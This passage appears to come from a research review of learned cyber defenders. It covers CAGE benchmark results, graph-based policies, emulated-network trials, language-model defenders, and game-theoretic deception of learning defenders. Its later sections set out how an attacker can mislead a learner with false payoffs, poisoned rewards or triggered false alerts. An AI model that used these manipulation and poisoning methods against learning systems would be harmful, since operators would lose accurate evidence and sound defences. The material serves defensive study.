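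King and colleagues slowed the attackers in a simpler way, by making B-line and Meander do nothing on half their turns. The winner of CAGE 2, from Cardiff University, has a separate policy for each attacker and uses a fixed rule to choose between them. Against the slow Meander it chose the policy for B-line, and in the worst case its score fell by 1,982 per cent. If that figure refers to 100-step games against Meander, the loss rose from about 17 points to about 346. One of King and colleagues' own defenders uses the same policy against every attacker. It lost half as many points to the slow B-line as to the normal one, and did about as well against the slow Meander as against the normal one.

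The Cardiff defender failed because it chose the wrong policy, so both of its policies may have been sound. Other designs that try to identify the attacker could have the same weakness. Du and Kiekintveld, for instance, gave their defender a model that infers the attacker's type from observable signals and plans accordingly. Such a model cannot correctly identify a new type of attacker, though it could still do well if the nearest known type calls for much the same defence.

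An attacker can also do far more damage without any new actions. Rice and colleagues changed how often the standard CAGE 4 attacker chose each of its existing actions. In several situations, it attempted an exploit 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, and escalated its access 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. When choosing its next target, it gave 64 per cent of the weight to machines where it already had root access, so it kept returning to disrupt them. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and the score of H-MARL Expert, the other reference defender, fell from −136 to −843.

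Rice and colleagues wrote these probabilities by hand and did not search for the defenders' weak points. But an attacker that spends more time on disruption would hurt any defender more, so the sixfold losses do not measure how badly the defenders adapted. The earlier test for a stale policy requires a defender trained against the new attacker, and this comparison does not include one.

### Attackers that learn

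A scripted attacker cannot search for a defender's weaknesses. To find them, researchers can freeze the defender and train an attacker against it. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that plans a complete attack and learns from the result. Its attacks worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard attacker.

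Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, went on to retrain the defender. They started with two defenders for CAGE 2, the Cardiff winner and KEEP, and gave the attacker two new actions:

- *Flooding* swamps a machine with traffic. The attacker cannot advance on that machine while the flood lasts, so the main use of flooding is to distract the defender.
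- A *stealthy exploit* breaks into a machine as before, but the defender's monitoring detects it 10 per cent of the time instead of 95.

Stealth makes a large difference over a whole attack. An intruder on a user machine needs at least two exploits to reach the operational server. If monitoring detects each exploit with probability 0.95, both go undetected at most once in 400 attempts. If that probability is 0.10, both go undetected 81 per cent of the time.

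Nobody knew the best way to use the new actions, so Potteiger and colleagues had the attacker learn it with PPO over 12,500 episodes of 100 steps. They compared two rewards for the attacker. The first, from CAGE 2, gave the attacker a point for every point the defender lost, excluding the penalties for restoring machines. The second used a *reward behaviour tree*, a branching checklist of attack stages that rewards the attacker for progress at each one. With flooding available, the attacker first had to flood three machines. It then earned rewards for moving from the user subnet into an enterprise server, from there into the operational server, and finally for disrupting the operational server repeatedly.

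They trained each attacker four times, kept the best version, and tested it for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of steps on which each attacker disrupted the operational server. B-line and Meander never disrupted it.

| Defender | New actions | Attacker with CAGE 2 reward | Attacker with staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | None | 3% | 66% |
| Cardiff | Flooding | 4% | 61% |
| Cardiff | Stealth | 7% | 72% |
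| Cardiff | Both | 24% | 67% |
| KEEP | None | 0% | 0% |
| KEEP | Flooding | 0% | 43% |
| KEEP | Stealth | 14% | 71% |
| KEEP | Both | 15% | 63% |

The most worrying result is in the top row, where the competition's winner fails on its own network against an attacker that has no new actions but was trained on a suitable reward. Anyone who had tested the winner only against B-line, Meander and an attacker trained on the CAGE 2 reward would have thought it almost impenetrable. The CAGE 2 reward trains attackers poorly because, although it gives a large reward for disruption, an untrained attacker rarely gets that far and so has little chance to learn how.

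The point can be put more exactly. Let J(π, ρ) be the score of a defender with policy π against an attacker with policy ρ. The defender's worst possible score is

W(π) = min J(π, ρ)

where the minimum runs over every attacker the rules allow. Nobody can compute W for a network like this. A tester can only train some attacker ρ̂ and measure J(π, ρ̂), which is never lower than W(π) and may be much higher. Such a test can reveal a weakness, but it cannot show that there isn't one.

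Even the attackers with the staged reward fell short of the worst case. Against KEEP, the attacker disrupted the server on 71 per cent of steps with stealth alone, but on only 63 per cent with both stealth and flooding. An attacker with both actions could ignore flooding and do at least as well as one with stealth alone. The staged reward probably held it back, because it gave no credit for anything else until the attacker had flooded three times.

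KEEP's perfect record on the original network is also hard to interpret. The learned attacker never disrupted the server, but it lowered KEEP's score to −42.1, compared with −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. KEEP may be robust there, or 12,500 episodes with this reward may not have been enough for the attacker to learn to beat it.

### Retraining against the new attacker

Potteiger and colleagues then froze the learned attacker and retrained KEEP against a mixture of that attacker, B-line and Meander. They left out the Cardiff defender because its rule for choosing between policies did not fit the method.

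| New actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

When both new actions were available, retraining raised KEEP's score against the learned attacker from −894.1 to −39.7 and cut the share of steps with a disruption from 63 per cent to zero. The defender's reward did not change, so the earlier low score seems to have come from an outdated policy rather than an unsuitable reward. Retraining also lowered the score by about six points against B-line and two against Meander. When stealth was the only new action, retraining lowered the score against B-line by ten points, and the learned attacker still disrupted the server on 8 per cent of steps.

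These results show that KEEP can learn to stop three particular attackers, all of which were in its training mixture. The paper reports no test of the retrained defender against any other attacker. The learned attacker had trained to beat the old KEEP, so its failure against the new one may only mean that the new KEEP blocks the route it relied on. A stronger test would be to freeze the retrained KEEP and train a new attacker against it. Potteiger and colleagues' algorithm can already train either side, so this would take little more than another run. Without that test, −39.7 is best read as an upper limit on the retrained defender's worst-case score.

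If the fresh attacker succeeded, the defender could train again, and so on. McFadden and colleagues recommend this kind of alternation, along with tests on strategies that neither side has met. The process might cycle, with each new defender forgetting how to stop an earlier attacker. Keeping B-line and Meander in the mixture was a sensible precaution against this, and every attacker the process produces could be kept as well.

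### Moving to a different network

Changes to the network can also hurt a trained defender's performance. Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines in CAGE 2, leaving the network's structure the same. Their best entry's total loss over six standard tests rose from 57 points to 166. Swapping two enterprise servers raised it to 172, while adding new routes between subnets raised it only to 71. The defender had learned what each position in its list of observations meant, and a swap put one machine's information in another's position.

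King and colleagues avoid this by treating the network as a graph. KEEP has a short list of features for every machine. A *graph neural network* combines each machine's features with those of its neighbours, then applies the same small set of calculations to every machine to produce a summary. After two rounds, each machine's summary reflects everything within two links of it. A final layer, also the same for every machine, turns each summary into a score for each possible action there. Because no part of the policy is specific to one machine, the order in which machines are listed doesn't matter, and a new machine just adds a few more scores. KEEP also maintains a summary of the whole network, which lets it weigh an action on one machine against an urgent problem far away.

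When King and colleagues shuffled every machine in CAGE 2, the scores of their two fully graph-based designs changed by less than 2 per cent. A third design also used a graph but joined the summaries into a fixed list at the end. Its total loss rose from 57 points to 1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random. Adding or removing a single machine generally did little harm to the fully graph-based designs, though removing an enterprise server lowered the score of one. Both performed poorly when eight added user machines nearly doubled the number of targets.

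King and colleagues trained an agent in Yawning Titan on a single random network of 40 machines and tested it on 50 new networks. It scored 0.996, where 1 means that the attacker never compromised anything, while two older methods scored 0.17 and 0.20. It stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 machines and declined on larger ones. They suggest that training on a larger network makes the agent learn a more general policy. That may be part of the explanation, but their agents trained on 10 machines scored 0.82 and those trained on 20 only 0.56, so the particular network or training run must matter too.

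Dudman and Bull tested their own graph-based design in CAGE 4, where five agents each defend one part of a network, and the parts differ in size. They compared ordinary PPO agents, a separate graph-based agent for each part, and a single graph-based agent copied to all five parts.

| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
| PPO with a reward for each agent's own part | −6,300 |
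| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 |
| Separate graph-based agents | −2,773 |
| One graph-based agent, copied | −2,048 |

The copied agent did best, probably because it could learn from all five parts at once. The result shows that one policy can cover networks of different sizes, but the agent had trained in all five parts, so it doesn't show whether the policy can defend a network it has never seen.

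The second row shows that the same reward can work for one agent design and fail for another. To give each agent clearer feedback, Dudman and Bull replaced CAGE 4's shared reward with one that counted intruders and unreliable services in the agent's own part of the network. The new reward left out the penalty for restoring machines and any direct measure of whether users could reach the services they needed. Ordinary PPO agents trained on it did worse than agents that acted at random. Graph-based agents trained on it did far better, perhaps because they chose among only five kinds of action and a fixed rule picked the target.

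A graph does not guarantee a good defence either. KEEP lost about 190 points in the same challenge, less than a tenth of what the copied agent lost. One likely reason is that four of KEEP's five agents concentrate on blocking traffic between parts of the network, which Dudman and Bull's agents cannot do.

### A trial on emulated machines

All the experiments described so far ran in simulators. Du and Kiekintveld cite transfer experiments in which success rates were as low as 66 per cent when policies moved from simulation to emulation. Nyberg and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on Crate, a Swedish cyber range. They trained graph-based defenders in a simulator for 2 million steps, varying the attackers, entry points and layouts, then had them defend 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time.

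An automated tool called Lore attacked from a machine that the defender could not see or act on. In its "guided" setting, Lore ignored machines off the fastest path to its target, a payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose machines more randomly and had more actions available. Every 30 seconds the defender received any new alerts, and it could respond by shutting down a machine or isolating it from other subnets, but it had no command to undo either action.

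An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step the defender paid

cost = Σ (confidentiality + integrity) + Σ availability

where the first sum covers the machines under Lore's control and the second covers those the defender had switched off. Cutting a machine off from other subnets cost half its availability rating. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes with four automated defenders, some with simulated staff at work on the network and some without. Five people with experience of log analysis also tried the task, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. These are the average total costs with staff present, with the part due to the defender's own actions in brackets:

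| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Trained, no false alerts | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Trained with false alerts | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| Human operators | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

The attacker's setting affected the costs more than anything else that Nyberg and colleagues varied. They also removed some machines in some episodes, which made no significant difference to any defender. This is mild evidence at best that the defenders generalise, because they removed only a print server and two other machines that the guided attacker did not target.

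Against the guided attacker, doing nothing incurred a lower total penalty than any automated defence. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that the penalty for intrusions would have to be about 30 per cent higher for any of the agents to be worthwhile. Their averages without staff give a similar figure, 25 per cent. With staff present, however, the best trained defender prevents 1,228 points of intrusion penalties but adds 4,157 points by defending, so the penalty for intrusions would have to be about 3.4 times as large.

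False alerts caused most of the damage. While staff were working, the monitoring falsely reported each kind of attack on each asset 3.3 per cent of the time, or about eight times in a two-hour episode. Each false alert could lead the defender to switch off a healthy machine permanently. Training with false alerts cut the total cost against the guided attacker by more than half, even though the simulated rate was only 1 per cent. Training at a rate closer to 3.3 per cent might reduce the total cost further.

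People were much better than the trained defenders at ignoring false alerts. Their total cost against the exploratory attacker was a third of the best trained defender's, but against the guided attacker they did no better than a defender that took no action. There were only five participants, so none of these figures is precise.

### Defenders built on language models

A defender built on a general language model takes instructions in words, reads logs and types commands. It does not need to train against a particular attacker, so it avoids overfitting to one such as B-line, but it can still handle an attack badly. *DefenderBench* (2025) tests such models on separate security tasks and reports a top overall score of 81.65, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Defending a network during an attack is harder, because one mistake can affect everything that follows.

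In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set language-model defenders against a language-model attacker that had objectives but no script. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or CYBER RANGES, which provides cyber exercises, so both companies have an interest in the results. The researchers ran the attacker first on undefended networks and then on defended ones. They tried three defensive setups, with one defender at a point the attacker had to pass, a defender on every machine, or one defender with full control of all the machines.

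On two emulated networks, with 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. Each session lasted an hour, and the defenders finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes. Much of the protection probably came from closing vulnerabilities before the attacker reached them, which works well if the vulnerabilities are known and nobody needs the affected services. The study counted captured targets and compromised machines but did not penalise interrupted work, so a defender that switched everything off would get a perfect score, as would the policy that locks every account.

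The military and enterprise exercises gave more mixed results. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 hosts when there was no defender and none when there was one. In an enterprise scenario, a defender using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and cut compromised hosts by 45 per cent, from 11 of 13 to about 6.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. It matched Opus 4.6 on the emulated networks and in the military scenario, where existing protections contributed to the result. In the enterprise scenario it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that the larger model had left in place. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the systems it was supposed to protect. The attacker took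 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

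## Attackers who mislead a defender that learns from them

Potteiger and colleagues trained their attackers to find gaps in a finished policy. If the defender is still learning, an attacker can also choose its attacks so that the defender learns the wrong lesson. This goes further than ordinary deterrence, in which poachers avoid a patrolled valley because that suits them that month. A deceptive attacker passes up a good target now to face a weaker defence later.

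### The Stackelberg security game

Most of the theory uses the *Stackelberg security game*. According to Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, models of this type underlie the scheduling systems of Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The defender has m guards for n targets, with m smaller than n. It commits to a *coverage*, a list of probabilities cᵢ that target i has a guard, which may add up to at most m. The attacker watches for long enough to learn these probabilities, but it doesn't know where the guards will be on the day. It then picks one target. If it picks target i, the expected payoffs are

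defender: cᵢRᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Pᵢ

attacker: (1 − cᵢ)rᵢ + cᵢpᵢ

The defender's payoff is Rᵢ if it stops the attack and a lower Pᵢ if the attack succeeds. The attacker's payoff is rᵢ if the attack succeeds and a lower pᵢ if it fails.

In the standard solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender chooses the coverage that gives it the highest payoff, given that the attacker will respond by attacking the target that is best for the attacker. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, it is assumed to choose the one the defender prefers. This assumption is reasonable because the defender can make the attacker prefer that target by lowering its coverage very slightly.

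In Gan and colleagues' example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 point and the attacker gains 3 points for A or 1 for B. If it fails, neither gains or loses anything. When the guard is at A with probability c and otherwise at B, the attacker gains an average of 3(1 − c) points by attacking A and c points by attacking B. These are equal when c is 3/4. The attacker then chooses A and gains 3/4 of a point on average, while the defender loses 1/4. Guarding A more often would send the attacker to B, where the guard seldom is, and guarding A less often would let more attacks there succeed.

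### Learning what an attacker wants

That calculation needs the attacker's payoffs, which a defender usually doesn't know but can infer from the attacker's choice of target. If the guard spends 70 per cent of the time at A and the attacker still goes there, A must be worth at least 2.33 times as much to the attacker as B. If the attacker switches to B at 80 per cent, A is worth at most four times as much. The defender can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range of coverage, which halves the range with each attack. Ten attacks narrow the break-even coverage, at which the attacker is indifferent between A and B, to about a tenth of a percentage point.

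The number of attacks a defender needs to learn from increases with the number of targets, n. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for which this number grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas for the best earlier method it grew with n³. Doubling the number of targets therefore roughly doubles the attacks needed, instead of multiplying them by eight.

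Old records are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) explains why a model that predicts attacks accurately can still lead to a bad defence. The data have to show how attackers respond to many different coverages, not just many attacks against a few. If a guard always split the time equally, a thousand attacks would all fall on A, and the defender would learn only that the attacker prefers A.

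### A lie that doubles the attacker's payoff

All of this assumes that the attacker chooses the target it really prefers. Suppose it instead acts as though A and B were each worth 1 point. When the guard spends 60 per cent of the time at A, the attacker goes to B and gets 0.6 points, although A would have given it 1.2. The defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive to the attacker and divides the guard's time equally between them. An attacker who really valued them equally would now be indifferent, so this one can attack A without contradicting its earlier behaviour.

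| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Acts as if A and B were worth the same | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

Gan and colleagues leave out both sides' gains and losses while the defender is learning, because they expect learning to be quick and its result to last. That seems fair here, since the attacker loses at most 1 point for each false choice and the deception earns it an extra 0.75 in every later round. Even after ten false choices, it recovers its losses within 14 rounds.

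### Why the best lie teaches the defender nothing

Equal coverage is this defender's *maximin strategy*, the coverage with the best worst-case outcome. Gan and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, at least one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy. A defender can work out that strategy from its own payoffs, so it gains nothing by learning from the attacker in that case.

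The proof is short. Let v be the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees. For each target, take the smallest coverage at which an attack there still leaves the defender with at least v:

zᵢ = max(0, (v − Pᵢ) / (Rᵢ − Pᵢ))

These coverages fit the budget, because the maximin strategy covers every target at least this much. In the example v is −1/2 and both coverages are 1/2. If the attacker poses as someone whose gains are exactly the defender's losses, the defender can do no better than z. The attacker then strikes t, the target it truly likes best under z. (If the defender leaves t uncovered, the lie may need a small adjustment.)

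Another lie could do better only if it led to some coverage z′ and target t′ with a higher payoff for the attacker. Since t was the attacker's best choice under z, t′ must have less cover under z′ than under z. An attack on t′ would then leave the defender with less than v, so a defender that can guarantee itself v would never choose z′.

Gan and colleagues add a stronger version. If the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some cover but none full cover, then every optimal lie by the attacker leads the defender to play that strategy. One such lie is to pretend to have payoffs exactly opposed to the defender's.

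The theorem lets the attacker imitate anyone who prefers success to failure, but the attacker has to know the defender's payoffs to calculate the best lie. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker who doesn't know the payoffs can still learn the best lie in a manageable number of trials, by acting out invented preferences and watching how the defender responds. The model assumes that the defender takes each trial for a new opponent, which fits a website with throwaway accounts better than a wildlife park.

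A more serious restriction is that the attacker must keep up the pretence indefinitely. This rules out a more harmful strategy, in which the attacker pretends for a while and then switches. Suppose the attacker pretends that B is worth 99 times as much as A, and the defender guards B 99 per cent of the time. In a single attack on A, the attacker then gains 2.97 points on average and the defender loses 0.99, nearly twice its maximin loss. Gan and colleagues exclude such switches because the defender would notice. With these payoffs the attacker would have little to gain anyway, since three rounds of pretending cancel the whole gain. But an intruder who needs to stop a factory only once may not care what the defender notices afterwards.

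### Deciding in advance how to use what is learned

The trick works because the defender always plays the best coverage for the payoffs it has inferred. Gan and colleagues propose that it instead commit to a policy, which here means a rule that assigns a coverage to each set of payoffs it might infer.

In the example, a defender that has inferred equal values could play (0.50, 0.49) instead of (0.50, 0.50). An attacker who truly valued both targets equally would then prefer B, so the impostor has to attack B too or reveal its deception. Attacking B gets it 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have got by being honest.

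If the defender always made this adjustment, however, taking one percentage point off B's coverage, an attacker could exploit it by pretending to value A 99 times as much as B. The defender would compute (0.99, 0.01) and cut B's coverage to zero, and the attacker could then take B in every round without contradicting its pretended values. Gan and colleagues use the adjustment only as an illustration, and their policies depend on what the defender has inferred. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker values B at 1 and A at either 3 or 1. It can keep the honest equilibrium for the first type and play (0.50, 0.49) against the second. Neither type then gains by imitating the other, and the defender gets −0.25 and −0.51 respectively, within 0.01 of what it would get against honest attackers.

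To compare policies, Gan and colleagues divide the defender's payoff under the policy by its payoff against an honest attacker of the same type, and take the lowest ratio over all types. They first add a constant so that no payoff is negative. With 1 added, the policy above scores 0.49/0.50, or 0.98. The defender's worst payoff would be a less useful measure because no policy can beat the maximin value against an attacker whose interests really are the exact opposite of the defender's. A policy that ignores deception would therefore look as good as any other.

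For a finite list of possible types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy, and under that policy no attacker gains by lying. For an unknown or infinite list, they offer a heuristic. The defender keeps the coverage it has learned, but picks at random among the targets that are equally good for the attacker and steers the attacker towards the one it picks, favouring targets where the defender would lose least. In the two-target example, a defender that inferred equal values would toss a coin. The impostor would then average 1 point, so it would still gain by lying, but only a third as much as before.

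Gan and colleagues tested these policies on randomly generated games, most of them with 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they added one more type, whose interests were the exact opposite of the defender's, the best policy did much better than the one that ignored deception, and the heuristic usually fell between the two. The best policy sometimes did nearly as well as the defender would have done against honest attackers. The second set of games is probably more relevant, because almost any attacker can pass for someone who simply wants to do as much harm as possible.

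### Deception in other games

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extended the analysis from security games to any finite game in which a leader commits and a follower responds. They proved that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and no others. The follower in effect threatens the leader, by behaving as though it would answer every other commitment in the way that hurts the leader most. A computer can efficiently find fake payoffs that would explain this behaviour.

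The gain can be very large. In one of their games, the leader earns 1 point if both players choose their first option and nothing otherwise. The follower earns 1 − x from its first option, where x is the probability that the leader chooses its own first option, and always earns α from its second. If α is 0.01, an honest follower ends up with 0.01 and the leader with 0.99. If the follower pretends that α is 0.99, it ends up with 0.99 and the leader with 0.01.

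The leader loses 0.98 of a point, but its maximin value in this game is zero. As long as the follower keeps acting on the payoffs it pretends to have, deception can take away only the gain above that value that the leader hoped to get by learning.

Real intrusions unfold over many moves. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, study games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. If the leader commits to definite moves, the maximin condition still determines which outcomes the follower can bring about by lying. If the leader may randomise, the condition becomes more complicated, and the follower can do at least as well by lying as against a leader who commits to definite moves. They also mention online shoppers who change credit cards to avoid the prices a website has tailored to them, a rare sign of such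 behaviour outside theory.

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a learner could adapt to being misled, because both players choose their learning algorithms. One player knows the game exactly and the other has imperfect information. The paper looks for pairs of algorithms in which neither player gains by switching. In some games, no such pair gives the less informed player the payoff it could secure as a leader who knew the game, even after endless rounds. Sometimes that player never learns which game it is in. In other cases it learns this but cannot profit from it, because the informed player would have hidden the truth if it had expected the other to use it.

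Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* They study a leader that announces at the start how it will respond to everything the follower might do. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that this leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even though the follower plans ahead and can mislead. They attribute the difference from an earlier, more pessimistic result to the leader's goal. Their leader maximises its average payoff over the types it expects, while the earlier one maximised its worst-case payoff. Gan and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, because deception did little harm among random types but a great deal when the attacker could pose as having interests opposite to the defender's. Poachers want ivory and parks want elephants, so their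 interests are closer to opposite than those of two players in a random game.

### Learning more slowly

A lie pays off only when the defender acts on it, so delay makes lying less attractive. Haghtalab and colleagues consider an attacker that discounts the future by a factor γ per round, perhaps because it may leave the game. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it has seen, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the attacker will never give up more than

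γ^D / (1 − γ)

in any one round for the sake of a lie. The defender then needs only a learning method that tolerates small errors.

To keep this figure below 0.05, the defender has to wait 51 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 757 if γ is 0.99. More patient attackers therefore require longer delays, and no finite delay is enough for an attacker that does not discount future gains. Delay also makes it harder to keep up with a changing threat. A network defender that ignored the latest 757 observations would be slow to notice a new exploit.

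Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, work out how the damage grows with the amount of lying. Their leader sets incentives, as a tax authority might, and does not guard targets. Over T rounds, the follower may depart from its honest choices by a limited total amount C, measured in squared deviations. Whatever learning rule the leader uses, its loss against the most awkward type of follower is at least of the order of

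max(log T, min(C, T))

and they give a simple rule that achieves this. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over 10,000 rounds is about 9 without manipulation and about 100 if C is 100. The proof relies on imitation: when a leader can tell two similar followers apart accurately, one of them can gain by posing as the other. A little manipulation can also help the leader. In one of their cases it partly cancels a bias in the leader's own estimates.

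A defender can also learn which coverages work without first identifying the attackers. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who faces changing numbers and types of attackers, each striking a changing number of targets. The defender knows every type's payoffs but not which types will attack next, and an adversary may choose the attackers based on everything that has happened so far. Even if the defender sees only the combined result of each round, its total payoff over T rounds falls short of that of the best single coverage in hindsight by on the order of √T. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the average shortfall per round to about a tenth.

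An attacker can still deceive a defender that has that guarantee, because the comparison takes the attackers' behaviour as given. If an attacker always acts as though A and B were worth the same, the best single coverage is equal coverage. A defender that plays it has no shortfall, but still loses a quarter of a point more per round than it would against the honest attacker. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) makes the similar point that when a leader's learning algorithm has this kind of guarantee, a follower that knows the leader's rewards can steer the leader towards an outcome the follower prefers.

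### False rewards and false observations

Some learners don't model an opponent and just repeat what has earned reward. An opponent can mislead them without falsifying anything. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a learner that picks the option with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for options it has seldom tried. LIZARD, the patrol algorithm, adds a similar bonus. Because such a learner responds to the whole record rather than to what its opponent is doing now, the opponent can build up a good record for one option and then change its behaviour. Suppose poachers leave decoy snares in one square, and rangers find one on each of 50 visits. If the poachers then stop, it takes another 50 empty visits to bring the average down to half a snare per visit. The paper's main theorem assumes that the opponent knows both sides' payoffs and can see the learner's running averages,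 which are strong assumptions to make about a poacher.

An attacker with access to the training process could change the rewards themselves. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study when such an attacker can make a learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice without changing the rewards much in total. This depends on whether some set of false rewards makes the chosen policy clearly best in every situation it leads to, while leaving the rewards for following it unchanged. If such a set exists, the learner soon settles on that policy, and the attacker has almost nothing left to falsify. If not, the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as training lasts, even against an ordinary algorithm with no special protection.

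This kind of protection comes from the problem and how the learner represents it. When a learner describes situations by shared features, a false reward for one action also changes its estimates for similar actions, which can make a targeted attack impossible. The proof covers only problems in which rewards and transitions are weighted sums of such features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated more complex environments this way, and their test still distinguished the vulnerable ones from the robust ones. They warn, however, that the guarantee may not hold in the original environment.

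*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a different limit, in which the learner receives a false reward on a fraction ε of time steps. The harm depends on whether these steps are random or chosen by the attacker. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a random 5 per cent of steps are affected, the false rewards can shift an action's average reward by about 0.05 at most. An attacker who can choose the steps could falsify every reward for an action that the defender tries on only 5 per cent of steps. Rare but important actions, such as shutting down a main server, would be the easiest to discredit.

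Many trained defenders are not exposed to such attacks once they are in service, because a pre-trained agent on a real network receives no rewards, as Dudman and Bull point out. The danger is greater for agents that keep learning, or that train on a simulator somebody else controls. But even a fixed policy acts on what it observes. In Nyberg and colleagues' trial, accidental false alerts led defenders to switch off healthy machines, and an attacker could trigger such alerts on purpose.

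### The right objective with the wrong evidence

None of these attacks needs a fault in the reward function. Let ρ be the rule by which the real attacker chooses its targets, c* the best coverage against it, and c̃ the best coverage against the attacker that the defender believes it faces. With J again standing for the defender's score, deception costs it

J(c*, ρ) − J(c̃, ρ)

In the two-target example this is −1/4 − (−1/2), or a quarter of a point. The loss due to the reward, L, is zero, because maximising the same payoffs against the real attacker would lead to c*. Accurate information would therefore remove the whole loss, but it would not help the company whose reward favours locking every account, because that reward is wrong even when every number in it is accurate.

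A defender can fail because its policy is stale or because its reward is unfit, and the two problems can look alike from outside. Operators can normally tell which it is by retraining the defender on the same reward. But if the retraining uses the same false evidence that misled the defender before, the defender will keep failing, and the operators may blame a reward that was right. Rewriting the reward would then leave the false evidence in place and might add a second fault.

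To tell the difference, operators need evidence that the attacker doesn't control. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that if the less informed player receives outside signals that become more accurate over time, it can reach the payoff that it could not secure through interaction alone. For a park, those signals might come from seized ivory or a separate survey of snares, and for a network, from a forensic examination or another victim's report. The attacker's choice of targets can influence some of these too, so the defender has to consider how hard it would be for an attacker to fake each source.

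## Planning against the worst case or the largest regret

A defender that cannot find out which attacker it faces can plan for a set of possible attackers. Suppose a park has to set its patrol plan before anyone knows whether this season's poachers will be local hunters or an organised gang. The rangers can concentrate on the river or on the boundary fence. The table gives the number of animals alive at the end of the season.

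| Policy | Local hunters | Organised gang | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the river | 90 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Patrol the fence | 50 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

*Maximin* compares policies by their worst results, and so favours the fence. *Minimax regret* compares each result with the best one available against the same attacker. Patrolling the fence leaves 40 fewer animals than necessary if the poachers are local, while patrolling the river leaves only 10 fewer than necessary if the gang comes, so minimax regret favours the river. Write J(π, z) for the score of policy π against attacker z, and J*(z) for the best score that any available policy gets against z. The two rules are then

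maximin: choose π to maximise min J(π, z)

minimax regret: choose π to minimise max [J*(z) − J(π, z)]

where z ranges over the set of possible attackers. If the herd dies out below 25 animals, the park should use maximin. If it can recover from 20, giving up 40 animals to save 10 from a gang that may never come looks like a poor bargain.

The park can also randomise. If it picks the river with probability 0.8, its expected regret is 8 against either kind of poacher, which is lower than under either policy alone. Randomising doesn't help under maximin here, because the fence is better against the gang and the gang is always the worse case.

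### Which attackers to include

Suppose the park also considers poachers who poison the waterholes and leave 5 animals alive whatever the rangers do. The worst result is now 5 for both policies, so maximin ranks them equally. Their largest regrets do not change, since nothing better was possible against the poisoners. But adding a policy can change how minimax regret ranks the others, even if the new policy is not selected. If the park could pay informers, and this left 10 animals alive against local hunters and 75 against the gang, the river's largest regret would rise to 55 and the fence's to 45. Minimax regret would then rank the fence above the river, though it would not select the informers. For a learned defender, the best available policy is the best one training has found, so a better training run can change the ranking of the others.

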